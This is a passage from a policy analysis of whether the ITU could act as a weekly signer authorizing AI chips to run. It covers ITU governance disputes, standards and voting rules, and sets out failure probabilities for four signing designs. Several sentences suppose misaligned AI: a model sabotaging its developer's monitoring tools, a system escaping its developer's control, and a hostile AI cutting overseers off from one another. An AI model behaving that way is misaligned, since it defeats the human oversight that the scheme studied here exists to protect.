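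The ITU was good at bringing people together, but the meetings gave it no power over AI. The Dialogue is for exchanging experience and building common approaches, and it will meet again in New York in May 2027. The summit is for displaying technology and announcing partnerships. The new AI for Good Global Commission, chaired by Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce, is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but it cannot make rules. The ITU (2026) and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched a pledge in November on AI's energy use, which applies only to those who sign it.

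Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission has more than 40 members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society, academia, or the American or Chinese governments. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected to states and companies shaping AI governance alone. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now said that the Dialogue had warned of AI's risks, while attendees at the summit spent the week listening to what industry means by "good".

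The consultations before the Dialogue may partly explain the difference. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The ITU belongs to governments, and its AI programme mostly gives them the training and access they ask for. If the same governments decided when to withhold a chip authorization, they might be less worried about AI than the other respondents, and many would be reluctant to stop machines they had only just gained access to.

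### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

Abeba Birhane leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and studies bias in AI systems. The organisers of the 2025 summit invited her to give a keynote speech on 8 July. She sent them an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. About two hours before the speech, they told her she would have to change it substantially or replace it with an informal conversation without slides, according to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*.

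They went through the slides together. Birhane removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and took out a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally downloaded data. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), Birhane says the organisers told her she could keep it if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it didn't incriminate those companies in particular. When she declined, they told her to withdraw. They changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide included. Birhane suspects that they relented because another speaker had casually suggested that she talk to *The New York Times*.

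The ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. It did not deny demanding the cuts, according to Coda Story, which published a shorter version of Birhane's account. Birhane said nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologized.

Most of the details come from Birhane, who was angry, but the ITU had ample opportunity to dispute them. The organisers may have worried about a defamation claim or a complaint from Israel, which is a Member State. Those worries would explain a cautious review a week before the speech better than an ultimatum that morning. The suggestion about extra logos is the most damaging detail, because following it would have kept the political message and hidden the companies. All five companies on the slide except Palantir were sponsors or partners of the 2026 summit.

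There is no evidence that any company or government asked for the changes. This is not very reassuring, because the ITU's ban on outside instructions does not stop its officials from guessing what a sponsor would dislike. Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the main stage that year, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society.

The Radio Regulations Board, which decides satellite cases, is separate from the summit's organisers and has been much more willing to stand up to SpaceX than they were to stand up to Microsoft. The dispute is therefore a reason to keep the signing key well away from AI for Good. Withholding an authorization would idle data centres belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would hurt them far more than an embarrassing slide.

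### Resolution 214 and the American proposal

The ITU's main mandate for AI is Resolution 214, which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. The resolution's title links AI to "telecommunications/information and communication technologies". The ITU's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* describes the organization's AI programme as guided by the resolution. The standardization assembly in New Delhi in 2024 and the development conference in Baku in 2025 each adopted an AI resolution for its own sector.

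The United States and Canada had jointly proposed the 2022 resolution, and European governments had submitted their own text. Four years later, the United States wanted to narrow the resolution. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, the American proposal for the Doha conference would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, deleted references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

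The change of name came from the White House. In September the State Department ordered diplomats in its international organizations bureau to use President Trump's new term, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The prohibition matters more than the name, because a weekly decision on whether AI chips may run is AI governance by any definition. Under the American text, the ITU could hardly have studied the idea, let alone held a signing key.

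African, Arab and European governments, Australia, and a group consisting of China, India and Viet Nam submitted five other proposals, which Rutkowski calls modest. The argument was over whether the ITU should keep helping governments think about AI policy, and none of the six sponsors seems to have wanted it to control AI development.

The ITU's closing announcement does not make clear whether the American prohibition survived in any form. CircleID lists AI standards and training among the conference's priorities, but these are technical help that the United States could accept, so they would fit either result.

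### Standards for AI models and chips

By March 2026 the ITU had published or was developing more than 470 AI standards and related documents. Many cover uses of AI in telecommunications, such as predicting call quality or balancing the load on a mobile network. A smaller group covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks.

Recommendation F.748.44, from March 2025, describes how to benchmark these models. Its backers call it the world's first international standard of its kind. The table of contents of the ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) lists six things to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The ITU says the standard should help companies improve their models and help users choose products.

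Another Recommendation, F.748.77, sets out the whole assessment process. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, testers establish what they need to know, prepare the data and equipment, run the tests, analyse the results and perhaps publish them. The Recommendation adds security and ease of interaction to the qualities worth measuring.

The ITU also has standards for AI accelerators, the specialized chips that a weekly authorization would control. *Metrics and evaluation methods for a deep neural network processor benchmark* (2020) covers chips that train and run neural networks, and *Metric and evaluation methods for AI-enabled multimedia application computing power benchmark* covers whole clusters. Both standards are meant to let buyers compare performance, and they don't address who may use the hardware or how to prevent an owner from tampering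 with it.

ITU's *Framework and requirements for the foundation model platform* (2025) covers the software platforms developers use to prepare data, train and deliver a model, and monitor it afterwards. Its headings include "model pre-training", but none concerns how large or risky a training run may be.

ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* lists evaluation standards for image recognition, forecasting, speech transcription accuracy and the number of words a system can produce per second. It lists no tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power grid or deceive the people supervising it. A model that did well on every listed test would be a better product, but it might also be more dangerous, and the scores would not measure how much more.

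The ITU's most relevant work is by its security study group, which is writing standards on threats from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). In July 2026 the ITU created a focus group to develop ways to identify these agents and keep people in control of them (ITU, 2026). The focus group plans to produce benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, which could eventually help a signer. However, it has hardly started, as its first meeting was due in Paris in November 2026, and it is mainly concerned with whether a bank or hospital can trust the agent it is dealing with.

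### Computing power networks

The ITU's standards for computing power networks sound as if they might already govern access to computing. Such a network keeps track of the machines available in different places and sends each job to a suitable one. For example, a moving car might need a quick answer from one nearby data centre and, a few minutes later, from another.

The ITU approved Recommendation Y.2501, which contains the basic design for a computing power network, in September 2021. The network's control system distributes information about available computing and storage, then matches those resources to users' needs, according to ITU's *Computing power network*. China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom, Huawei and a Beijing university supported the work, according to ITU's *Computing Power Network* (2021). Three of the five had also sponsored New IP, but Y.2501 only adds a service to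 existing networks.

The series grew in 2025. Y.2500, ITU's *Computing power networks* (2025), defines the terms. Y.2502 comes closest to an authorization because it describes how a network discovers, registers, identifies and authenticates computing resources before assigning work to them (ITU, *Computing power network*, 2025).

Authentication here means confirming that a machine is what its operator says it is. If the check fails, the network can send the job elsewhere, but the machine stays on and its owner can use it for anything else. A company that trains models in its own data centre never has to join such a network. Y.2502 also leaves out authentication across several networks, so it doesn't provide the beginnings of a worldwide system.

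A register of machines would help inspectors find data centres without trusted chips. But this one would list only the machines that owners wanted to share or rent out, and a government hiding a military cluster would leave it off. The Y.2500 series shows that some ITU members know a great deal about scheduling computers, but that knowledge has little to do with stopping them.

### Who wants the ITU to govern AI

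People who favour a larger role for the ITU usually cite its membership first. Almost every government belongs to the ITU, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which wrote some of the first intergovernmental AI principles, has 38 members, most of them rich. The ITU also deals with technical details that diplomats at the UN in New York tend to avoid. Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of its standardization bureau, argued in July 2026 that standards are the most practical way to start cooperating on AI, because governments cannot agree on much else.

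That is a good argument for writing standards at the ITU but a weak one for giving it a veto over chips, because standards are voluntary and therefore easier to agree on. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said at the same summit that binding global rules are essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

Researchers who compare international institutions as models for AI have mostly looked at bodies other than the ITU. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues distinguish four jobs: building scientific consensus, setting and monitoring standards, sharing access to AI, and doing safety research together. For standards, they draw on bodies that deal with aviation, nuclear energy and money laundering. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in the same year that an international organization certify whole countries, with trade restrictions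 on those that fail. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) studied export controls and nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. They treat the biological weapons treaty as a warning because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

These comparisons favour organizations that can check what states do. The ITU's frequency register relies mainly on declarations, so it would be a strange model for policing AI. But the signer in Buterin's scheme has a narrower job than the agencies these researchers have in mind. Somebody else could inspect the data centres while the ITU held a key, provided it knew when to withhold its signature.

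The United States has become steadily more hostile to global AI rules. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration named the ITU among the international bodies involved in AI governance, and complained that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He compared people who warn of catastrophe to those who warn about climate change. AFP describes the speech as a rejection of international supervision in general (*Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

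China says it wants global AI rules, made mainly through the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that supports standards work at the ITU and similar bodies. The proposal for a new organization suggests that China does not want the ITU to be the world's AI authority.

Chinese institutions have nevertheless worked hard on the ITU's AI standards. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the work to turn the foundation-model benchmark into a testing system. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group and works for the American chip company Broadcom, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organized. If the ITU used its own benchmark to decide whether to sign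 a chip authorization, whoever wrote the benchmark would decide what counts as safe. Stokel-Walker concludes that benchmark writers already decide this, which overstates the power of a voluntary standard.

A government can also support global rules without agreeing to let outsiders shut down its data centres. China's regulator summoned Nvidia because it was suspicious of location checks alone, and nothing in China's 2025 proposals would let foreigners stop Chinese data centres.

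### Whether the ITU could recognize a dangerous AI system

The ITU's leaders understand what people fear about AI. In her July speech, Bogdan-Martin mentioned agents that may soon build other agents with little oversight, and the warning that humanity's next AI system could be the last it can control. She asked the audience to use their "AI agency" for good, and described training courses, a robotics contest and digital identities for agents. These may be worthwhile, but none would help anyone decide whether a particular system is too dangerous to leave running.

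To make that decision, a signer would need to see the most capable models before release, because a dangerous one might never reach the public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some unreleased models by agreement with the companies. The ITU's account of its AI work describes neither similar access nor a laboratory for such tests. A signer would also need staff who could tell an alarming result from a badly designed test. The ITU's AI programme gives its employees plenty of practice at finding experts, which helps, but they would still have to judge between experts who disagreed.

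The UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a job closer to this. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is a co-chair. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control, in which it examined a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Borenstein reports that the panel warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The ITU belongs to the panel's joint secretariat and helped select its members, but it does not write the panel's findings.

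A slight but real possibility of harm also does not settle whether to withhold a signature. The panel has warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. Somebody would have to decide how much risk justifies idling at least 90 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

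Governments could try to set the threshold in advance by asking the ITU's study groups to write a test for dangerous capabilities, with a score at which the signer must refuse. This would make good use of the ITU's experience, and a fixed score would be harder to bend than a judgement made in a crisis. But such a standard would have regulatory consequences, so a single delegation could ordinarily block it. The country whose companies were closest to the threshold would have the strongest reason to object.

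## Four ways the ITU could sign, tested week by week

Even if an outside body could tell the ITU when an AI system had become dangerous, the ITU would still need an organ to act on the warning and a rule for what happens to the chips if that organ does nothing. The rule usually matters more than the choice of organ.

The four designs below are illustrations, and nobody has proposed any of them. They all assume that governments have already given the ITU the legal power to sign.

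- The Secretary-General's office signs every week under a standing instruction that lists the reasons to refuse.
- A new board of twelve independent experts decides. They know about AI rather than radio, but governments elect them and they vote under the Radio Regulations Board's rules.
- The 48 states on the Council vote.
- A smaller group of states, perhaps the ten with the most at stake in advanced chips, decides under its own agreement. ITU staff only guard the key and carry out the group's decisions.

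Each design also needs a default. With weekly approval, the chips stop unless the organ votes for a new signature, while with automatic signing, staff sign every week unless the organ votes to withhold the signature.

### An ordinary week

In most weeks there would be no alarming news about AI, and the ITU would only have to sign. The Secretary-General's office could do this routinely. The other three designs would be just as easy if signing were automatic, because staff would do the same work. Weekly approval would be very hard for the ITU's organs because they rarely meet.

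| Organ | Recent example | Time | Weekly deadlines passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Regulations Board | From the end of one meeting on 3 July 2026 to the next on 26 October | 115 days | 16 |
| Council, ordinary business | From the end of its session on 8 May 2026 to an extra meeting on 25 August | 109 days | 15 |
| Council, urgent business | From the Secretary-General's report on 14 August 2026 to that extra meeting | 11 days | 1 |
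| All Member States, by correspondence | From a Council vote on 26 June 2025 to the deadline for replies on 20 October | 116 days | 16 |

The extra meeting in August was about whether Doha was safe enough for the November conference. The ITU's *Convening of an Extraordinary session of the Council* (2026) set aside three hours for it. The staff had been watching the security situation since April, so the Council took even longer than the eleven days.

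The Radio Regulations Board is even slower to consider new evidence. The ITU's *Internal arrangements and working methods of the Radio Regulations Board* (2008) requires governments to send submissions at least three weeks before a meeting, and late ones normally wait for the next meeting. The deadline for the meeting that opened on 29 June 2026 was 8 June. If a government had sent a warning on 9 June, the Board would normally have considered it on 26 October, after at least 19 weekly signatures had fallen due.

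A new board could meet by video every week instead, but enough members would have to attend. Under No. 146 of the Convention, the Radio Regulations Board tries to decide unanimously, and if it fails, at least two-thirds of its members, or eight of twelve, must vote in favour. The two-thirds is of all members, not just those present, and members cannot vote by proxy, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

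Suppose all twelve want to sign and have no doubts about AI safety, but each has a 10 percent chance of being ill, travelling or otherwise unreachable in any given week. The chance of a halt because five or more are missing at once is about 0.4 percent a week, or 20 percent over a year. With a 5 percent chance of absence, the yearly figure is about 1 percent.

Engineers could build either default into the key. Threshold signing divides a private key into shares, so that a set number of holders must cooperate to produce a signature. If a signature required eight of twelve shares, any five members could stop the chips by refusing. If it required five shares, eight members would have to refuse, and the 20 percent risk from absences would fall to about 0.02 percent. Dividing the key would also be safer than leaving the whole key with the staff, who could use it against the board's wishes.

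### How often a signer would miss a week

Even with automatic signing, equipment breaks and people make mistakes. If a signer has a probability *p* of missing any one week, the probability of at least one miss in *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A *p* of 0.1 percent, or one miss in about 19 years on average, still gives a single signer about a 5 percent chance of causing an accidental halt within a year.

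Under the three-of-three rule, the three signers together must produce 156 signatures a year. If they fail independently, the yearly chance of an accidental halt is about 14 percent. Over ten years it is about 79 percent, compared with 41 percent for one signer. For the combined yearly risk to fall to 1 percent, each signer could miss only about one week in 15,500, or roughly one every 300 years.

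Nobody knows whether the ITU could keep its rate of missed deadlines down to even 0.1 percent. ICANN takes great care over the domain name system's root key, yet it had a jammed safe at its fortieth key ceremony. A weekly signer that missed one deadline in forty, with no signatures in reserve, would stop the chips more than once a year on average.

An accidental halt might be short, because the chips would start again once the late signature arrived. A halt of a few hours would cost AI developers money but probably do no lasting harm to their work. It could be much more serious for a hospital or emergency service that relied on AI running in a commercial data centre.

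A spare key at another site would help if the two sites rarely failed together. Suppose each site has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given week, and one failure in ten, such as a strike or a software fault, affects both. Spare keys would then cut the yearly risk that at least one of three signers fails from 14 percent to about 1.6 percent. They would not help if the organ had not decided whether to sign.

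A grace period would let the chips run for an extra week after an authorization expired. An accident would stop them only if it lasted into a second week. If one in ten missed weeks led to a second, the yearly risk of an accidental stop with three signers would be about 1.5 percent. The extra week would give hospitals time to prepare, but it would also give time to anyone trying to cut the trusted chip out of a machine. Every deliberate pause would also start a week later, which could be too late with a fast-moving AI system.

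Publishing each signature a week early gives the same protection against accidents, but here each signer could decide separately. If only the ITU did it, the ITU would lose its ability to stop the chips for that week, while the other two signers could still stop them on time. If all three did it, no one could stop the chips on time.

### A serious warning that divides governments

Suppose that on a Tuesday a government testing institute reports that a new model has been sabotaging the tools its developer uses to monitor it. The developer disputes the result. Some governments want a pause, and others think the test was badly designed. The current authorization expires that Friday.

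Any five of the board's twelve members can pause the world's chips if every signature needs approval, or prevent a pause if signing is automatic. So when five, six or seven members want a pause, the chips stop under weekly approval but keep running under automatic signing, even with the same people and evidence.

The Council decides by a simple majority of those voting yes or no. In June 2025 it held a secret ballot on China's offer to host the 2027 world radiocommunication conference in Shanghai. According to the ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (2025), 48 states cast ballots, but five abstained and one ballot was invalid. That left 42 yes-or-no votes, so China needed 22 and won by 25 to 17.

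| Who decides | Votes needed to pass a motion | Smallest group that can stop the chips under weekly approval | Smallest group that can prevent a pause under automatic signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-member board | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Council, all 48 states voting | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Council, 42 states voting | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Ten states, by consensus | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for the Council assume that a tie defeats the motion, which the ITU says is the rule at its conferences. In these figures, when the Council does vote, the default matters only in a tie. If 25 states want a pause and 23 do not, the chips stop under either default.

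The default matters mainly because the Council might not vote by Friday. It could be out of session, short of a quorum, or tied up all week in arguments about procedure. Any of these would stop the chips under weekly approval, but under automatic signing the chips would keep running even if 40 of the 48 governments were alarmed.

Abstentions would make the outcome harder to predict. Many governments without AI laboratories might not want to choose between the United States and China. If 16 of the 48 abstained, 17 votes would be enough to stop the chips or keep them running.

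The vote on Shanghai suggests how such a week might go. According to the ITU's record of the debate, China accused the United States of practising "hegemony in the name of consensus" and called a late rival bid invalid because it did not name a host city. The Council first had to vote, by 24 to 16, on whether to end the debate. It then needed member states to confirm its choice of Shanghai, and ITU's circular (2025) gave them until 20 October to reply. Of those, 108 agreed, 12 objected and 27 abstained, according to RCC's *The next World Radiocommunication Conference and Radiocommunication Assembly* (2025).

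If a decision to pause needed the same confirmation, automatic signing would continue for at least 16 more weeks. The members could shorten the consultation, but the ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* give them six weeks to reply about calling or cancelling certain assemblies.

In the small group, the default would apply unless all ten states agreed. The United States and China would both be members, and if they read the warning differently, consensus would be impossible. The group could vote by majority instead, but the governments with the most chips would then have little reason to join.

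The Secretary-General could act fastest, and there is a recent precedent for giving her a standing instruction. At its August 2026 meeting, the Council authorized her to cancel the Doha conference if it became unsafe or impossible, and to hold it in Geneva in January instead. She was to consider advice from the UN's security department and coordinate closely with the Council, according to RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026). The instruction was well designed, with a clear default, outside expert advice, and a fallback with a set date and an extra cost of CHF 1.51 million.

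It was also an easy case, because most of the Council had spoken in favour of Doha and the Secretary-General never had to cancel. In a divided week, the requirement to coordinate with the Council would cause trouble, because each side would claim that it entitled them to a decision, and the Council might not meet until after Friday. She would probably sign, since refusing without clear authority would be a far more dramatic act.

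### Ending a pause

Governments would also need to decide what happens by default once a pause has begun. Suppose signing is automatic and eight board members vote to stop the chips. If they have to renew the decision every week, any one of them can end the pause by changing sides.

The members could instead make a pause last until eight of the twelve voted to resume. Five members could then keep the chips off indefinitely, even after most of the board had decided that the danger was over. A compromise would be to end each pause after four weeks unless eight members voted to renew it. A year-long pause would then need about a dozen renewals, and a mistaken one would end within a month if the board did not renew it.

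### A major power demands a halt or an exemption

A government's demand for an exemption from a pause is easy to refuse, because the same signature works on every device. Signing for one country's machines would end the pause for everybody.

How hard that would be depends on the design. With automatic signing and weekly renewals, the government would need to win over one of eight board members. In a small group that had to renew its pause by consensus, it would only need to vote no. A Secretary-General would have to resist alone, which would be difficult if the demand came from the government that nominated her.

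Another danger is that a government might demand a halt because a rival was ahead in AI, and present this as concern about safety. It might also threaten a halt to get sanctions lifted. Under weekly approval, it would need five members of the board, 24 states on the Council, or only its own vote in the small group. Under automatic signing, it would need eight members of the board, 25 states on the Council, or all ten members of the small group.

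The three-of-three rule strengthens the argument for automatic signing. If the ITU misses a real danger, the other two signers might still refuse to sign, but they cannot override a wrongful refusal by the ITU. Suppose that in some crisis each signer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing and a 50 percent chance of missing a real danger. If they acted independently, the chance of a wrongful halt would be about 14 percent, and the chance that all three missed the danger would be 12.5 percent. In practice they would see much of the same evidence and face pressure from the same governments, so the other two would be a less reliable backup than these figures suggest.

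There is a good argument against automatic signing. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a mistaken pause should want the chips to stop whenever the signers are unsure. Automatic signing also fails badly in an emergency that stops people from communicating. If a hostile AI system cut the board's members off from one another, signatures would keep going out.

Governments could reduce this danger by making the staff's authority to sign expire every three months unless the board renewed it. Five board members could then stop the chips at each renewal, but not in between. A shorter period would protect better against an emergency but create more opportunities for blackmail.

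### The design closest to the ITU's habits

The Secretary-General's office, signing automatically under a standing instruction, would best fit how the ITU works. Its staff already apply written rules to routine cases, and the Doha decision shows that the Council will delegate an urgent choice when it can describe the circumstances in advance. The twelve-member board would resist pressure better, but it would have to work far more quickly than the Radio Regulations Board does. The Council is too slow for weekly decisions. The countries with the chips would most readily accept a small group of states, but this design would hardly use the ITU's independence. If the same states also controlled the other two signers, three signatures would give little more protection than one.

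The Secretary-General design would still need a much more precise instruction than the one for Doha. "Unsafe" is a workable test for a conference because a security department can assess the risk of missiles and closed airports. For AI, governments would have to name the outside institutes whose findings counted and state how many had to agree. For example, the Secretary-General might have to refuse to sign if two of three named institutes certified that a system had escaped its developer's control. She would then have less discretion, so a government would gain less by threatening her.

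No list would cover every danger, so the office would also need somewhere to send unexpected cases. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board already considers matters that its own rules cannot resolve. A small board, always on call, could do the same for chip authorizations. It would need eight votes to stop the chips, and each pause would have a fixed length.

The signing office would need a second site, trained deputies, its own funding, and a key divided so that neither the Secretary-General nor any single employee could use it alone. It should rehearse refusing as well as signing, because an office that had signed several hundred times in a row without ever practising a refusal might find it very hard to stop.
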